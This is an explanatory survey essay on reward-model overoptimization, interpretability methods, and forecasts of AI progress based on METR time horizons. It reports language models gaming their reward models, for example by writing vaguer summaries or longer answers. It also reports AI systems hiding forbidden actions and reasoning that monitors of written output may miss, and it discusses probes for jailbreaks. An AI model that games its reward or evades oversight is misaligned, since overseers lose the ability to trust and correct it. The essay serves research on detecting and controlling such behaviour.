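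"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" reports experiments on small artificial environments, such as grids and random mazes of states, in which the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That figure depends on how the environments and rewards were generated, so it is a poor guide to how common the problem is elsewhere. The paper's stopping rule is hard to use in practice because nobody can bound the angle between a reward model and what people want, or list the constraints that a language model will meet during training.

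*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance and should therefore accept a principled limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI systems. The premise seems right for human preferences. Gao and colleagues did predict the gold score at larger searches, but only because they could measure it at smaller ones. The conclusion is harder to apply, because developers who cannot locate the breaking point also cannot tell whether a proposed limit lies below it, although a lower limit is less likely to exceed it.

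### Features that the reward leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it omits something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward depends on only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but increasing any of them uses limited resources. The paper's first theorem states that if the robot's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one, so it would not have finished optimizing.

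One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but rewards the system only for the first two. The squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. Suppose that no value can fall below zero, and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7.

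| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value rises and then falls, as in the experiments with reward models. Here it ends only slightly below where it started, because no attribute can fall below zero. A second theorem gives the condition under which the loss grows without limit as the minimum of an omitted attribute gets lower. Roughly, the condition is that gains in some attributes cannot offset ever larger losses in others.

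The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the robot can vary each attribute separately, subject only to the limit on resources. This builds in a trade-off between every pair of attributes, so it is no surprise that the omitted ones suffer. In real settings, each action an agent takes affects many things at once. A restaurant that cares only about its ratings still has to serve safe food, because customers who fall ill leave bad ratings. Many things people value are linked in this way, so a proxy that includes enough of them may protect the rest.

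That protection weakens as the optimizer becomes more capable. A restaurant that learns to fake its ratings no longer needs safe food to be rated highly. As AI systems find more ways to get one attribute without another, the error a proxy can safely have shrinks. Whether reward models improve faster than this margin shrinks is an empirical question.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a language model to write summaries that were consistent with the source text. The summaries rapidly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The reward did not measure specificity, and the model could easily become more consistent by being less specific, because a vague summary makes fewer statements that could be wrong.

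### Disagreement between reward models

Researchers can look for errors without asking people by training several reward models and comparing their scores. If the models score an answer differently, at least one of them is wrong.

For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out human comparisons, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when the researchers optimized a language model against one of them, the reward models disagreed more and more about its answers. This disagreement revealed a fault that didn't show up in the held-out test.

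Averaging several reward models also gave better results than using one. In one summarization test, a language model using the average of five reward models beat the starting language model 90% of the time, while one using a typical single reward model beat it 85.3% of the time. Averaging gave its full benefit only when the five reward models had differed since the earliest stage of training.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) concluded, from experiments with simulated labels, that averaging several reward models removes the need to stop training early. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and found errors that all the reward models shared. In one set of human comparisons, about 8% of answers were lists, among both the preferred and the rejected answers. After a language model was trained against the average of five reward models, roughly half of its answers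 were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length. The reward models had learned from the same comparisons and extrapolated in the same wrong way, so they agreed most in the cases where disagreement would have been most useful as a warning.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that an error shared by all the judges cannot be detected from their scores alone. Suppose that judge j gives an answer the score q + eⱼ, where q is the answer's true quality and eⱼ is the judge's error. Adding any amount h to q and subtracting it from every eⱼ changes the shared error but leaves every score, and therefore every disagreement, the same. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the panel. That evidence must also be accurate, because noise in an outside measure of quality looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

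Using judges from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that k such judges are worth is

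k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.39),

which is about 2.2 for nine judges and never exceeds 2.6, however many more are added. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Climate scientists face the same problem when they average models that share code.

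No AI system was being trained against these judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model trained on math problems, with the average verdict of four evaluators as its reward. Training went more smoothly than with one evaluator, but eventually the share of correct answers fell while the reward kept rising.

Averaging judges' scores still has some value. Afrin and Shihab had judges choose among 32 answers that a very weak language model wrote for each of 120 math problems. Averaging five judges' scores led to a correct choice on 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than a single judge achieved on average. A perfect judge would have reached 37%. The panel also overrated its chosen answers less than a single judge did. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly improve on the plain average.

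### Fresh labels

After some training, developers can get the outside evidence by having people compare the language model's current answers, and then use those comparisons to fit a new reward model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory supports this approach, since a person who keeps updating the robot's reward can avoid the losses that a fixed reward causes.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, the final gold score is

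R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Covering the distance of the single-round peak in four rounds instead of one would multiply the gold score at that distance by 1 + log 4, or about 2.4. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in the rounds sum to the total distance.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a small language model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The best results came from pooling the labels from all rounds and restarting from the original language model each time. Averaging the reward models from different rounds added little, at least for the smaller reward models.

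Training worked badly when each round continued from the previous round's language model, which is the case the formula describes. The average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. This is not quite a fair test of the formula, because it works best with short rounds, and Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and often went past the peak. The result does show that new labels may come too late to repair a language model that has already gone wrong.

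The fresh labels in this experiment also came from a gold model. Human labelers would have to notice what is wrong with the new answers, and answers that look more correct after training could mislead them as they misled the reward model.

### Limits on distance and outside evaluations

A limit on the KL divergence is cheaper than new labels, but it does not detect the reward model's errors. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping early. They suspected that this result depended on the training settings. A limit also does not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. A harmless change to a language model, such as a different style of greeting, can produce a large KL divergence, while a harmful change can produce a small one.

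In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping training when a detector flagged reward hacking produced a better language model than using a KL penalty did. However, GPT-4 judged the models, so the comparison also depends on a proxy.

*EvalStop* (2026) compared several rules for stopping runs that had begun to exploit their reward model. A rule based on a plateau in the training loss caught 38.3% of these runs and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off in both. Stopping every run at a fixed point saved the most computing time but cut short 64.5% of the healthy runs. A rule based on a separate evaluation stopped 1.5% of the healthy runs, and 98.3% of its alarms were correct.

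The separate evaluation is also a proxy, but a developer who uses it only to decide when to stop training is less likely to exploit its errors. Choosing the best of 20 saved versions of a language model means comparing 20 options, while training adjusts millions or billions of parameters. If developers add the evaluation to the reward, training will start to exploit its errors too, and they will need another evaluation to decide when to stop.

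## Simplified descriptions of neural networks

An evaluation tests a language model only on the requests it includes. Some researchers also study the calculations that produce the model's answers, hoping to predict how it will respond to requests nobody has tried. They call this work mechanistic interpretability.

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can print out every number it computes, but there are too many to make sense of. For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of a large network produces thousands of numbers, called activations, and most have no obvious meaning. Researchers therefore replace the activations with something simpler. They may keep only the few directions in which the activations vary most, list a few active "features" such as "this text is about basketball", or draw a circuit diagram of how features affect one another. Each of these descriptions is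 a model of the network, which is its target system.

A simplified description of a neural network ought to be unusually easy to check. Fisheries scientists never see the true number of cod, and climate scientists have only one Earth. Researchers can run a neural network a million times, record its activations without measurement error, and rerun it with a single number changed. They can also replace part of the network with its simplified description and compare the results with the original's, much as banks compare a risk model with the full pricing model, though they still have to choose which inputs to use.

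### Brackets and computer code

That choice made a large difference in experiments by Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023). They trained small networks on 200,000 strings of brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. The networks had to predict each closing bracket, which must match the most recent bracket still open.

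The networks had two layers and seemed to solve the task in two steps. The first layer computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second used this to find the correct earlier opening bracket. A layer directs its attention by computing a list of numbers, called a query, for the current position and a similar list, called a key, for each position it could attend to. It gives the most attention to the positions whose keys best match the query.

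Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

- They kept only the directions in which the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings varied most.
- They sorted those keys and queries into clusters and replaced each key or query with the center of the nearest cluster.
- They made the layer look only at the best-matching position, where the original spread its attention over several.

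When reduced to four directions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost every time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements it often differed, although the original still got nearly all of them right. Clustering had the same weakness, so anyone relying on either version would have expected the network to fail where it succeeded. A simplification that looked only at the best match was faithful on new arrangements, but it slightly overestimated the network's accuracy on strings nested more than ten deep, where the original was right about 75% of the time.

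The strongest directions seem to have captured mainly coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. Suppose a key has two parts. The first is +10 for even depths and −10 for odd depths, and the second is +1 or −1 and separates depths of the same parity. Keeping only the first part preserves 99% of the variance but loses the information needed to choose between two open brackets at even depths. The straight line fitted to the fertilizer data also accounted for over 99% of the variation.

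Larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java programs had a similar gap. Their simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. More deeply nested Java caused no such gap, perhaps because programmers leave other clues to which bracket comes next. The simplified versions did worst at predicting names repeated from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head, a component that looks back at earlier text, reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. This head seemed to copy whatever had followed an earlier occurrence of the same text.

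The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They expected that simplifying a whole circuit at once might widen the gaps. Fitting the simplification to more varied data would probably close some of them, but this requires knowing in advance which kinds of input will matter, and the simplification may still drop features that vary little.

### Sparse autoencoders and the substitution test

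In a language model, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to find these directions. It approximates a layer's activations x by

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

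where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. There may be millions of features, but only a small number are active for any one token. Training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ × (a penalty on active features).

A larger λ gives a shorter list of active features, which is easier to read, but a worse reconstruction.

Researchers name a feature from the texts that activate it, and the name can be misleading. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) notes that a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

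The substitution test checks the reconstruction without using any names. Researchers run the language model up to the chosen layer, replace x with x̂, continue the calculation, and measure how much the loss rises. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

A small rise in loss can represent a lot of lost ability. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.2 with the autoencoder, and would be 12 with the layer's activations set to zero. The "loss recovered", a common score, is then (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2.0), or 98%. But DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that, for well-planned training runs, the part of the loss above a floor of about 1.69 shrinks roughly as C^(−0.154), where C is the computing power used in training. By that formula, a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 is equivalent to dividing the training computing power by about 25. For a much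 weaker language model, a rise from 4.5 to 4.7 would be equivalent to dividing it by only about 1.6.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) used this kind of conversion to argue that the best autoencoders were much worse than their published scores suggested. Inserting a single autoencoder usually degraded a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but warned that the right curve for a given language model is hard to find. In 2024, OpenAI researchers similarly reported that an autoencoder with 16 million features reduced GPT-4 to roughly the level of a language model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

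The average loss can barely change even when the substitution causes large errors on rare tokens. If the substitution cuts the probability of the correct token from 99% to 1%, the loss on that token rises by 4.6. If this happens once in 1,000 tokens, the average rises by only 0.005, and if it happens once in a million, the change is too small to notice. Requests to help with an attack, or situations in which a language model might deceive its user, may be about that rare in ordinary text. Training an autoencoder on ordinary text also does little to make it represent these cases well, because they contribute so little to the error that training minimizes.

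### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders preserve information that matters for safety. They wanted to detect harmful user requests. The standard tool is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations, using weights learned from labeled examples.

They trained their probes on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on similar prompts and on 3,850 prompts of other kinds. The new kinds included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to trick a language model into complying, and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous question. A probe on the raw activations was almost perfect on all the tests, scoring 0.999 out of 1 on the new kinds of prompt.

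Probes that used autoencoder features did worse. No single feature fit even the training examples well. Probes with about 20 features did well on the training and test sets but clearly worse on the new kinds of prompt. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe with few features to choose from should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

They also trained probes on the whole reconstruction x̂. The table gives the drop in score compared with a probe on the raw activations.

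| Autoencoder | Training set | Test set | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After extra training on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction seems to have lost almost nothing on the test set, but on the new kinds of prompt the drop is 27 times as large for the original autoencoder and 16 times for the retrained one. The pattern matches Friedman's experiments, but in a much larger network and on a task that people care about.

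Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. The autoencoder may have failed to learn a concept that the language model has, or "harmful intent" may never have been a simple combination of the language model's concepts. They consider the second explanation worse for autoencoders because it suggests a fundamental problem with the method, whereas better training might fix the first. The features did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. One of the best features at separating harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this before the final comparison, so the raw probe benefited too.

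*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from tests on many datasets. Adding autoencoder probes to ordinary ones gave no consistent improvement, and simple methods could find faults in the data about as well. Newer autoencoders had improved on reconstruction loss, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that this measure may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about. Smith and colleagues advised researchers to spend much less effort on it.

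### Anthropic's replacement model

Describing a whole calculation requires simplifying many layers at once. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of a block of neurons from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and all later ones. Replacing the neurons with these features, while keeping the original attention heads, gives what Anthropic calls a replacement model.

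The largest replacement model for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Agreement on ordinary text would be higher, because the test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors build up from layer to layer. If each of the 17 blocks independently preserved the right answer 96% of the time, all of them together would preserve it only half the time. The researchers also trained the features on the original's activations, but later features in a replacement model receive activations that earlier ones have already distorted.

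To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction to each block that cancels its error, and fix the attention at its values in the original network. The corrections guarantee that the result gives exactly the same answer as the original, so the match is no evidence that the description is right. The corrections have the same role as the discrepancy term that made O'Hagan's straight line fit the machine. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the two networks may still use different mechanisms, and compare the match to that between a curve and an approximation that is exact at one point.

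They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram in which arrows show how strongly each active feature increases or decreases the activity of others. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so they remove the least influential parts of the graph. This typically reduces the number of features and other nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the explained behavior. The graph shows what information the attention heads moved from one token to another, but not why they moved it.

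Training a replacement model to use few active features can distort its description of the network. Suppose the network computes B from A in an early layer and C from B in a later one. A cross-layer feature that detects A can write C's effect directly into the later layer, skipping B. Training favors this shortcut because it needs fewer active features, and the replacement model still gives the right answer. But the resulting diagram shows an arrow from A directly to C and omits the step in between, so someone using the diagram to block C by removing B would not find B there.

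Even so, the method has been useful to other researchers. Neuronpedia describes replications and extensions by people from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's researchers said in a companion paper that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Intervention tests

Researchers can also test an attribution graph's predictions on the original network. If the graph shows feature A strengthening feature B, suppressing A should weaken B.

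Ameisen and colleagues tried this on the sum 36 + 59 in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the graph, one group of features computed that 6 + 9 ends in 5, another estimated the total at around 92, and together they gave 95. The researchers then suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6. As the graph predicted, this weakened the features for the last digit and left those for the approximate total mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98. The last digit of 9 + 9 is 8, as if the model had used the remaining digit twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the answer was 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the calculation would fail, but not what the wrong answer would be.

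The result of such a test depends partly on how researchers do it. In most of these tests, they reversed a feature's sign instead of setting it to zero, which can produce activations that never occur in normal use. They also kept attention patterns fixed, so the tests could not detect effects that worked by changing those patterns. Because a feature writes to several layers, they also had to choose which layers to change. For a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", the features for "Analytics" worked mostly through other features in layer 13 and above. The method held those later features constant if they were within the range of layers being changed, so extending the range would shrink the measured effect. For each group of features in this test, the researchers used the range with the largest effect on the output, so the sizes they report are at the upper end rather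 than typical.

Researchers face a similar choice when they test a circuit by switching off everything outside it. Suppose a network's output is a + b, where b averages 5 and varies between 4 and 6 from one input to another, and the proposed circuit contains only a. If the researchers set b to zero, the output is about 5 too low and the circuit looks badly incomplete. If they set b to its average, the error is at most 1 and the circuit looks fairly good. If they take b from a randomly chosen input, the error can reach 2. All three results are correct. Setting b to zero tests whether the output depends on b at all, while setting it to 5 tests whether the output depends on the variation in b. Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found in 2024 that published faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to such choices, including some that had seemed insignificant. A score of 90% therefore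 means little without a description of how it was measured.

An intervention can create the effect that a researcher thinks it has revealed. Suppose a layer has an activation u that differs between prompts about cats and prompts about dogs but affects nothing later on, and an activation v that would strongly affect the output but is always zero in practice. The values of (u, v) are (2, 0) for a cat prompt and (0, 0) for a dog prompt. A researcher tests the diagonal direction, which weights u and v equally, by copying the cat prompt's value along it into the dog prompt. This changes the dog prompt's activations to (1, 1). Because v is now active, the output changes, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network uses the diagonal direction to tell cats from dogs, when it uses neither u nor v for this.

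Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that a popular search method could find such directions, which they called an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method. Both sides may be right, because a flawed training procedure can produce the illusion even if the definition is too broad. A reasonable precaution is to check whether an intervention keeps the activations within the range that occurs in normal use. The dog prompt's (1, 1) is outside that range.

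Tests that start from a diagram are also unlikely to detect what it leaves out. If the diagram omits step B, researchers who suppress only the features it shows may never disturb B. To find the omission, they would have to change parts of the network that are missing from the diagram and check whether this has any effect.

### Present uses and hopes for fuller explanations

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's new focus on solving safety problems directly and measuring progress by results.

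Anthropic announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Its team had long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now favors work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, partly because the need is urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only what it writes may miss more. Investigators also need to know what happened inside AI systems that attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

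Tools that translate internal activity into ordinary text have been more tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on them, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense. In one such method, a language model describes the activations in words, and a second model reconstructs the activations from that description. This is another reconstruction test, with similar limits. If the reconstruction is accurate, the text must contain the relevant information, but the second model might be decoding the text in a way that no human would.

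Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's own neurons can describe its calculations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. If so, researchers may not need an autoencoder's reconstruction, which would remove one source of error.

Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire went further in an essay of October 15, 2026. He argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This looked like an arbitrary mixture, but Cammarata thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. A preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. About 90% of these cases had one main function and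 about 7% had two.

In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, but now finds a single main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, and the larger uncertainty is in what counts as one meaning. If a person can always find a theme linking cats, cars and flames, the percentage partly measures that person's ingenuity. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda thinks the essay's definition is too loose, and Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* (2026) against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like comparison.

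Goodfire also has a substitution test. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of language model raised the loss by only 2.9%. But if the original loss were 2.0, the scaling formula above would equate that increase with training on about a third of the computing power. The 2.9% is also an average, and the remaining 8% of activations would still be a lot to read.

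Nanda also objects that a neuron for pointed objects might do something dangerous only when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, too many to check by hand. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is still to come. Goodfire has automatic descriptions that predict when neurons will be active. A harder test would be to write such descriptions from ordinary text and use them to predict, on unfamiliar jailbreaks, both when neurons will be active and what effects interventions will have. The DeepMind autoencoders lost the most information on such jailbreaks.

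## Forecasting models of AI progress

Forecasters who predict what AI systems will be able to do in two or five years can test their models directly only by waiting, whereas researchers can test a circuit diagram by running the AI system it describes. Many forecasters start from a chart first published in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. The chart shows the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long each task takes a person.

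### METR's time horizon

By 2026 METR's test suite had 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and the longest would take a person about 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR uses them. Software engineers make about four timed attempts at each task, and the task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful times. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable measurement, for instance because too few people succeeded. Each AI system then tries the tasks several times, and a program marks the results.

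For each AI system, METR fits the equation

log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β). Suppose that β is 0.6 and the horizon is 60 minutes. The AI system should then succeed on 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

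METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each system's release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

Anyone who extends this line into the future assumes that the equation fits the tasks, that the horizon measures an ability people care about, and that the trend will continue. Each assumption can fail separately, and good evidence for one is little evidence for the others.

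### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's equation implies that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this with METR's public results for 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a flexible curve built from polynomial pieces. They required f never to decrease and to be the same for every AI system, but otherwise fitted its shape to the data. The fitted curve was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, meaning that half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute ones.

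On a flat stretch, a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon. Suppose an AI system succeeds on 52% of two-minute tasks and 48% of half-hour tasks, with a steady decline in between. Its horizon is about 8 minutes. If its success rate rises by 2 percentage points at every task length, its horizon becomes 30 minutes, nearly four times as long. On the ordinary slope from the earlier example, the same gain would lengthen the horizon by about 10%. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both look the same on METR's chart.

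METR's tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks. To test which curve predicts better, Nguyen and Fithian divided these families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them, and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for every group. Keeping each family in one group prevented a model from scoring well by predicting a task from its near-copy. Both of their spline models beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy they used. Most of the gain came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For most single systems the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest ones the old and new curves nearly coincide. The reanalysis therefore changes the earlier part of the chart more than the recent part, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

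They also plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the horizons they had corrected. METR's chart may therefore track ability well, even if its values in minutes are slightly wrong.

The held-out tasks came from the same range of lengths as the rest, so this test, like setting aside a random fifth of the fertilizer data, does not check the model outside that range. Tasks that take a person a week might form another flat stretch, or a steep one. Nguyen and Fithian raise this possibility themselves and point out that checks on a straight-line model would not detect it.

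### What the hours measure

Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks represent real work and that the human times are accurate. ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR treats each time as exact, although it may be based on only a few attempts, and excludes failed attempts. Accounting for them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between engineers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

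An error that multiplies every human completion time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so the growth rate stays the same. Only an error that changes with task length would affect the trend. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

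The horizon is least certain for the best AI systems, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks used to measure the horizon are contrived and that the sample of engineers is small and biased. Every task must be one that a program can grade, none involves working with other people, and mistakes rarely have consequences. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the 50% threshold because few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. That is a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days of anyone's job, but it is a weaker objection to the trend, because if β stays the same, the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the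 50% horizon.

Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR test on understanding videos and a large study of ordinary work tasks, both of which found only a weak link between human time and AI difficulty. METR's update of November 2026 added more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though METR found that they were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

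Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares charts of AI progress with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI systems internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This evidence deserves some weight because most people want to know how AI performs on real work. But the figures partly depend on which tasks employees choose to hand over, and a few months is a short time for comparing growth rates.

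### An S-curve and the systems that came after it

Growth that looks exponential often levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data supported this at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading AI systems, the latest from November 2025:

h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂)),

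where h is the horizon, d the release date and γ the ceiling. The curve is steepest halfway to the ceiling, and their fit put that point at June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve by minimizing errors in the horizon itself, which gives most of the weight to the few latest systems, while METR minimized errors in the horizon's logarithm. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and both scores come from the data used for fitting. METR's line accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithms, and the agronomist's line did slightly better.

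Ge and colleagues proposed a second model to explain the slowdown. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began to train into AI systems in 2024. They estimated that growth in the first had begun to slow in November 2024 and that growth in the second would begin to slow in June 2026. In this model, each new technology sustains progress only for a while, so progress stops without another breakthrough. The model stayed close to METR's projection until about July 2026 and then leveled off.

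They said later data should decide between the forecasts, and that data soon arrived. The simple S-curve was halfway to its ceiling in June 2025, when the best horizon was a little under 2 hours, which implied a ceiling of around 4 hours. By April 2026, even the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was above that. In May, Marcus gave the longest horizon as 16 hours. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

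METR's original trend also turned out too low. Starting from about an hour in March 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives 5 hours in July 2026 and 7 hours in November. Ge and colleagues' second model would have been leveling off by then, at less than 10 hours by the same rough arithmetic. METR has since changed its tasks, so the comparison is not exact, but dividing the 27 hours by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 still gives almost 12 hours.

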